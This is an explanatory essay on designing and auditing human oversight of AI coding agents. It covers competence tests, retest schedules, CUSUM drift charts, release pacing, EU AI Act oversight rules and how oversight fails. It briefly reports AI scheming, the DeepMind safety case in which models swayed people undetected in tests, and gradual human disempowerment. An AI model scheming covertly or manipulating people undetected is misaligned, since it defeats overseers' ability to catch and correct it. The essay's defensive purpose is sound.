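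An overseer's current opinion is a poor standard for checking whether her values have shifted. Before engineers start working with AI agents, the team can record each engineer's answers to difficult questions, such as how much privacy to give up for safety, along with her reasons. It can later ask the same questions again and compare her new answers with her old ones and with those of people who have not worked with the agents. A different answer may mean she has learned something. But if she can't name a new fact or argument that changed her mind, someone else should decide such questions until the team understands why her answer changed.

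### When nobody needs the overseer

Overseers can also lose their influence while their judgment stays sound. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to humanity as a whole without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
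2. People keep these systems useful by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose much of this influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
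6. People could eventually become unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

For over a century, about 60% of national income in the United States has gone to workers, so the economy has never had to function without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI make more of the decisions.

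This argument is about the future and has no experimental support. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' point about competition is easier to check on a small scale. The engineers' team can track how many changes go live without human approval and how often managers overrule an engineer's rejection. If both figures rise, retesting the engineers will not restore their influence.

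### Expiry dates and retests

Each entry in an engineer's competence domain should have an expiry date, because some changes in the field go unnoticed. If an unnoticed change is equally likely to come at any point in a 12-week qualification, she will work for an average of six weeks with test results that no longer apply. Setting the expiry at six weeks would halve that time but double the testing.

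Some events should end a qualification early:

| Event | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The agents get a new version | The types of change it writes, starting with those where a fault would do the most damage |
| One type of change becomes much more common | Whether engineers still have enough time for it, and their overall catch rate with the new mix |
| A cue stops predicting faults | Every type of change for which the engineer relied on that cue |
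| A real fault gets through that no planted fault resembled | All the engineers, on variations of that fault |
| The review tools or time limits change | The same types of change under the new conditions |

An early version of Anthropic's safety policy required new tests of AI models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has since proposed a law requiring companies to redo their risk assessments whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. A company could retest its overseers on the same occasions.

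The team also needs to track what happens to changes after approval. For each one, it can record the type of change, the agent's version, the cues the engineer relied on and any fault that appears later. It should compare changes over the same period after approval, for example by counting the faults found within 60 days. Otherwise the latest changes will look best because their faults have had less time to surface. If the team rarely learns how a type of change turned out, a specialist can study a random sample of those changes.

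### A chart for detecting change

A slow fall in the catch rate is easy to overlook if the team judges each week separately. The statistician E. S. Page introduced a method for detecting such falls in 1954, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It adds up small departures from normal until they are too large to ignore:

- Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of planted faults that the engineers miss in week t, and k is the number the team allows before the total rises. The total starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long run of good weeks cannot offset a later decline.

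Suppose the eight engineers judge 40 planted faults a week between them. They should miss about eight if they catch 80%, and 12 if they catch 70%. The team sets k halfway between, at 10, and raises an alarm when S reaches 6. In this example, a new version of the agents arrives at the start of week 5:

| Week | Faults missed | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 + 8 − 10 = −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 + 7 − 10 = −3 | 0 |
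| 3 | 11 | 0 + 11 − 10 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 + 12 − 10 = 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 13 | 2 + 13 − 10 = 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 12 | 5 + 12 − 10 = 7 | 7: alarm |

None of the last three weeks looks alarming on its own. Engineers who truly catch 80% of faults would still miss 12 or more in about 9% of weeks. With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once every two years if the rate stays at 80%, and takes three or four weeks on average to detect a fall to 70%.

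The chart's usefulness depends on how closely the planted faults resemble the agents' real ones. If the team keeps planting the same kinds while the real faults become subtler, S will stay near zero even as the engineers miss more real faults. The team should keep adding faults that someone recently missed, and restart the chart each time, because harder faults would raise S even if the engineers had not got worse. The team also needs a separate chart for false alarms.

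### When AI changes faster than people can requalify

Retesting takes time. Suppose the team needs eight weeks to collect a new version's faults, have specialists confirm them and test all eight engineers. If each new version invalidates the old results and goes into use at once, then:

- share of time qualified = 1 − (time to requalify ÷ time between versions), or zero if this is negative

The engineers need eight weeks to requalify on each new version. If a new version arrives every 12 weeks, they are qualified a third of the time. If one arrives every six weeks, they are never qualified, because each version is replaced before they finish requalifying on it.

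The team can avoid this by keeping the old version in use until the engineers have qualified on the next one. The engineers then stay qualified, but their agents are always at least eight weeks old. The team can also speed up requalification by letting the new version handle only a few types of change at first. Neither method helps with developments outside the company, such as new tricks from attackers who use AI.

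AI companies face the same problem on a much larger scale. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

In November 2026, Anthropic decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He has also proposed a legally required wait, initially 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could lengthen.

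The 14-day wait gives people some time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one, and Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, values the practice it gives at pacing. But the wait covers only that one use of the model, and it ends whether or not anyone is qualified to oversee that use. If requalifying took eight weeks, a 14-day wait would cover a quarter of it, and a 60-day wait would be just long enough.

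During the wait, research also continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from Lifland's group to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Lifland estimates that using the 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These forecasts are very uncertain, but the delays are all much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing could provide.

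Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the wait hopelessly short. Even if six more generations of models remained before people lost control, and all progress stopped during each wait, the waits would gain only 84 days in total. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do. A less drastic change would be to make 14 days the minimum and end the wait only when the overseers have passed tests on the new model. Outsiders would have to set those tests, because a company in a hurry would be tempted to make them easy.

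## Judging whether an oversight scheme meets its conditions

The eight engineers built their oversight scheme and work in it every day, so someone else should decide whether it is good enough. Suppose the company's head of security has to accept or reject it. She can't reread hundreds of changes a day, so she has to judge the scheme from its records. She should start by assuming that it doesn't work, then check whether the records contain enough evidence that it does.

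### Seven kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What she should see | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Competence domain | A list for each engineer of the types of change she can judge and the conditions she needs, with a test behind every entry | All eight lists are the same, or none of them rules anything out |
| Test results | Catch rate, false alarm rate and number of faults for each type of change | One accuracy figure covers everything |
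| Routing records | Who judged each change, and which changes went to a specialist or waited | Nothing waited in the busiest week of the year |
| Live catch rates | Planted faults caught, missed and escalated each month | The engineers catch every fault, and the faults are the same as last year's |
| Practice logs | What each engineer repaired without AI, and when | An engineer logged four hours of practice and a full load of reviews in the same week |
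| Retest dates | An expiry date for each entry, and the version of the agents that wrote the test cases | The agents have had a new version since the last test |
| Power to stop the agents | Timed drills, every real stop, and what later happened to the person responsible | Engineers need a manager's permission, or those who stopped the agents lost their bonuses |

Some of these signs can have innocent explanations, so they are reasons to look closer. For example, a team might go a year without needing to stop an agent. The head of security can check whether its engineers really have the power to do so by asking one of them, without warning, to stop an agent and timing how long it takes. Penalties for rejecting or escalating changes are harder to find because managers rarely write them down. She can compare the pay of engineers who often do either with their colleagues' pay, and ask the engineers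 privately what happened to the last person who held up a release.

She can also draw 30 approved changes at random and check whether each reviewer was qualified for that type of change on that day and had enough time. If one approval in ten broke the rules, the sample would include at least one such approval 96% of the time. The team should not choose the sample or know about it in advance. If the team can't produce a record showing that a condition was met, she should treat it as unmet.

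### Finding the weak point

Oversight can still fail when all the records are in order. Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions that can help the head of security find out why. For monitoring, overseers need to receive the relevant signs in time, notice them and interpret them correctly. For intervention, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an effective action with acceptable drawbacks has to be available.

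When the Python expert reviews Rust, she fails to notice the fault even though the line is on her screen. Training might help her, but it would not help an engineer who finds a fault in the payment system and can remove it only by closing the shop on its busiest day. That engineer needs a way to switch off one feature at a time.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who oversees what, with which tools and under which rules. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight and might each leave the work to the other, which is also a risk with the engineers' second reviews. The trials suggest the template helps people spot gaps, but did not measure whether it reduces harm. The framework also doesn't specify how many missed faults are too many, so the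 head of security still has to decide.

### A safety case that took oversight for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to do the same.

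Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, objected that DeepMind had assumed this oversight without demonstrating it. The safety case did not specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly someone can intervene or how anyone would switch the model off.

The reviewers also pointed to disasters that ordinary oversight failed to prevent, even though nobody involved was trying to hide anything. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

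The two accidents do not show that a scheming model would get past DeepMind's staff. The reviewers had little contact with the company, which may have had unpublished arrangements, and DeepMind had acknowledged several of the weaknesses. It is also unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on the model's release. Still, the head of security should reject a scheme whose only evidence is that an engineer approves every change.

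### What European law will require

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of the EU AI Act's main rule on oversight. Companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system safely. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Policing and border control can be exempt from this two-person check if the law considers it disproportionate.

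The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers organisations that use high-risk systems. These organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

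Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates for both:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without having to comply with either article. The same regulation weakened a more general duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand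 it well enough.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include writing software, so the engineers' scheme probably falls outside both articles. The head of security could still use the articles as a starting point, but they include no minimum catch rate or method for testing competence. A company might try to satisfy Article 26 with training certificates.

The rule on automation bias is weaker still, because people can know about a bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the rule is hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on the companies that build AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A builder can put a warning on the screen, but the organisation using the system decides how much time an overseer has for each case.

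### Do such rules make matters worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they demand. It argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let government agencies and their suppliers escape responsibility for the harm. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) warns that American policymakers are now making a "human in the loop" their default safeguard for AI in government.

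However, people are sometimes good overseers. Green himself notes that child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and people in the routing experiments corrected some of the AI's mistakes. Whether people can oversee an algorithm depends on the type of case, so a general answer is unhelpful.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it requires effective oversight by competent people, not just someone's presence. The strength of this reply depends on how well the Act is enforced. Gaube and colleagues warn that these requirements are difficult to turn into tests that a company can pass or fail. Technical standards could help, but they are late, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the rules.

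Manheim and Homewood offer a better answer, although they do not present it as a reply to Green. They demand a case for adequate supervision, which has to explain which risks the oversight addresses, what it needs to work, how it could fail and when someone will review it. They accept that sometimes no method is good enough. Green's own proposal is similar. He wants to keep oversight, but would first require an agency to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that people can oversee it. The public would then review the plans, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

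Public approval makes sense for a government agency, since people often can't avoid dealing with it. A software company could instead show its evidence to customers. Green's criticism is convincing against rules that only require a person to be present, but much less convincing against rules that require evidence of how well that person performs.

### A verdict on the engineers' scheme

The agents now submit 373 changes a day, because the engineers need time to practise. Suppose the head of security checks the records and finds them accurate, 5% of the changes of each type are faulty, and turning away a sound change still costs $1,000. The engineers are qualified to judge 123 of the changes for which a fault would be costly. Suppose 15 of these affect who can see customer data, and that a missed fault costs $200,000 in those 15 and $50,000 in the other 108.

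| Type of change | Number a day | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an engineer's competence, cheap to undo | 100 | The AI reviewer catches 70% of faults, and engineers recheck ten changes | Accept, if the team can really undo them |
| Inside, costly | 108 | Engineers catch 80% of faults in tests and in live work | Accept |
| Inside, customer data | 15 | Engineers catch 80%, but a miss costs four times as much | Accept only with two reviewers, either of whom can reject |
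| Outside, cheap to undo | 90 | The AI reviewer has passed a test, but no engineer can recheck its work | Accept only if a specialist rechecks a sample |
| Outside, costly and urgent | 20 | The Rust specialist catches 90% of faults, and no other specialist has taken a test | Accept for Rust, reject for the rest until their specialists pass |
| Outside, all others | 40 | Nobody has passed a test | Reject; the changes wait |

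The verdicts on the 108 costly changes and the 15 customer-data changes follow from the expected losses. If a missed fault costs $50,000, one engineer's review has an expected loss of $577 per change, compared with $950 for waiting, so review is still better. If a missed fault costs $200,000, the expected loss with one engineer's review rises to $2,077, so waiting is better.

If two engineers review each customer-data change and either can reject it, the expected loss falls to about $550, assuming their errors are independent. Two reviews are better than waiting as long as both engineers miss the same fault less than about 8% of the time. That rate would be 4% if their errors were independent, but colleagues share blind spots, so the team should measure it. If at least one reviewer catches each of 36 planted faults, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 8%. The engineers already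 give 15 changes a day a second review, which is enough to cover the customer-data changes, but switching to those changes would lose them the random sample they use to compare reviewers.

About four faulty changes a day would still get through, nearly three of them cheap to undo. Missed faults among the 108 costly changes would do about $54,000 of damage a day. Holding back all 108 would cost more, about $103,000 a day, but the head of security may still decide that the company should not run a program that fails this often. If so, she should ask for better agents or fewer changes, because the engineers are already working at their limit.

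She should also reject any claim that a person approves all of the company's code, because the AI reviewer decides 190 changes a day and engineers recheck only ten of them. This is mostly automated control, though it may be sensible for changes that are easy to undo. Finally, her acceptance should lapse when the agents get a new version or an alarm shows that the engineers' catch rate has fallen.

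### When nobody qualifies

The redesigned encryption routine is among the 40 changes that wait each day. Rejecting it is easy if the company can live without it. For some uses of AI, though, the company may badly want the system and be unable to find anyone who can judge its work. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen then. The company has four main options:

| Option | Example | Main weakness |
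|---|---|---|
| Narrow the use | The agents may change anything except encryption | A change elsewhere can still affect encryption |
| Slow the work down | A cryptographer gets three weeks to study the routine | More time doesn't help if nobody could judge it at any speed |
| Change what people judge | An engineer checks a proof that the old and new routines give the same output | The proof may leave out something important |
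| Rely on other evidence | The team runs hidden tests, then tries the routine on a few customers | Tests can miss rare failures |

Narrowing what the agents are used for is usually the best first step, because the company can do it at once and reverse it later. Changing what overseers are asked to judge can recover some of the benefit lost by narrowing. Slowing down helps when the problem is too little time, including when new versions of the agents arrive faster than overseers can requalify.

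Other evidence can be enough on its own when failures are frequent and easy to undo, but it is weak protection against rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use. Testing works especially poorly for encryption, because an attacker will look for cases the tests left out.

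Some machines work safely without anyone watching each decision. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which is too fast for human oversight. Engineers build strict limits into it instead, which they can do because they understand the engine and the situations it will meet. An AI agent that edits a large program meets situations nobody has listed, so fixed limits protect less, though they can still keep the agent out of a customer database.

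### Is human oversight then pointless?

If nobody can judge a system's work, requiring human approval largely just slows the system down and gives the company someone to blame. An approval from someone who can't tell good work from bad adds no protection, and even a slightly useful reviewer can do harm if the company relaxes its other safeguards. Suppose an automatic test catches 60% of the faults in Rust changes, while the Python expert catches 44%. If the company drops the test because a person now approves every change, the share of faults that get through rises from 40% to 56%. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers can become scapegoats for failures their organisations caused.

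But people can oversee a system without approving each piece of its work. Gaube and colleagues also describe overseers who track a system's results over many cases and have it retrained or redesigned, and others who enforce laws and contracts. An engineer who can't judge an encryption routine can still keep agents away from it. She can also notice if strangers start logging in to customers' accounts, and restore the old version of the routine. These tasks need their own kinds of competence, which the team can test, for example by staging break-ins on a copy of the system and measuring how many she notices and how quickly she responds.

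Like auditing, this works only while someone can still repair the harm. If a faulty routine exposed customers' passwords on its first day, restoring the old version a month later would not make them secret again. Manheim and Homewood warn that reviewing a system's actions afterwards is not enough to prevent a loss of control over AI. When damage could be hidden and permanent, someone has to show beforehand that the system is safe. If nobody can, the company should not use it for that task. The head of security can make that decision without understanding encryption, because she only needs to know that nobody has shown the routine to be safe.
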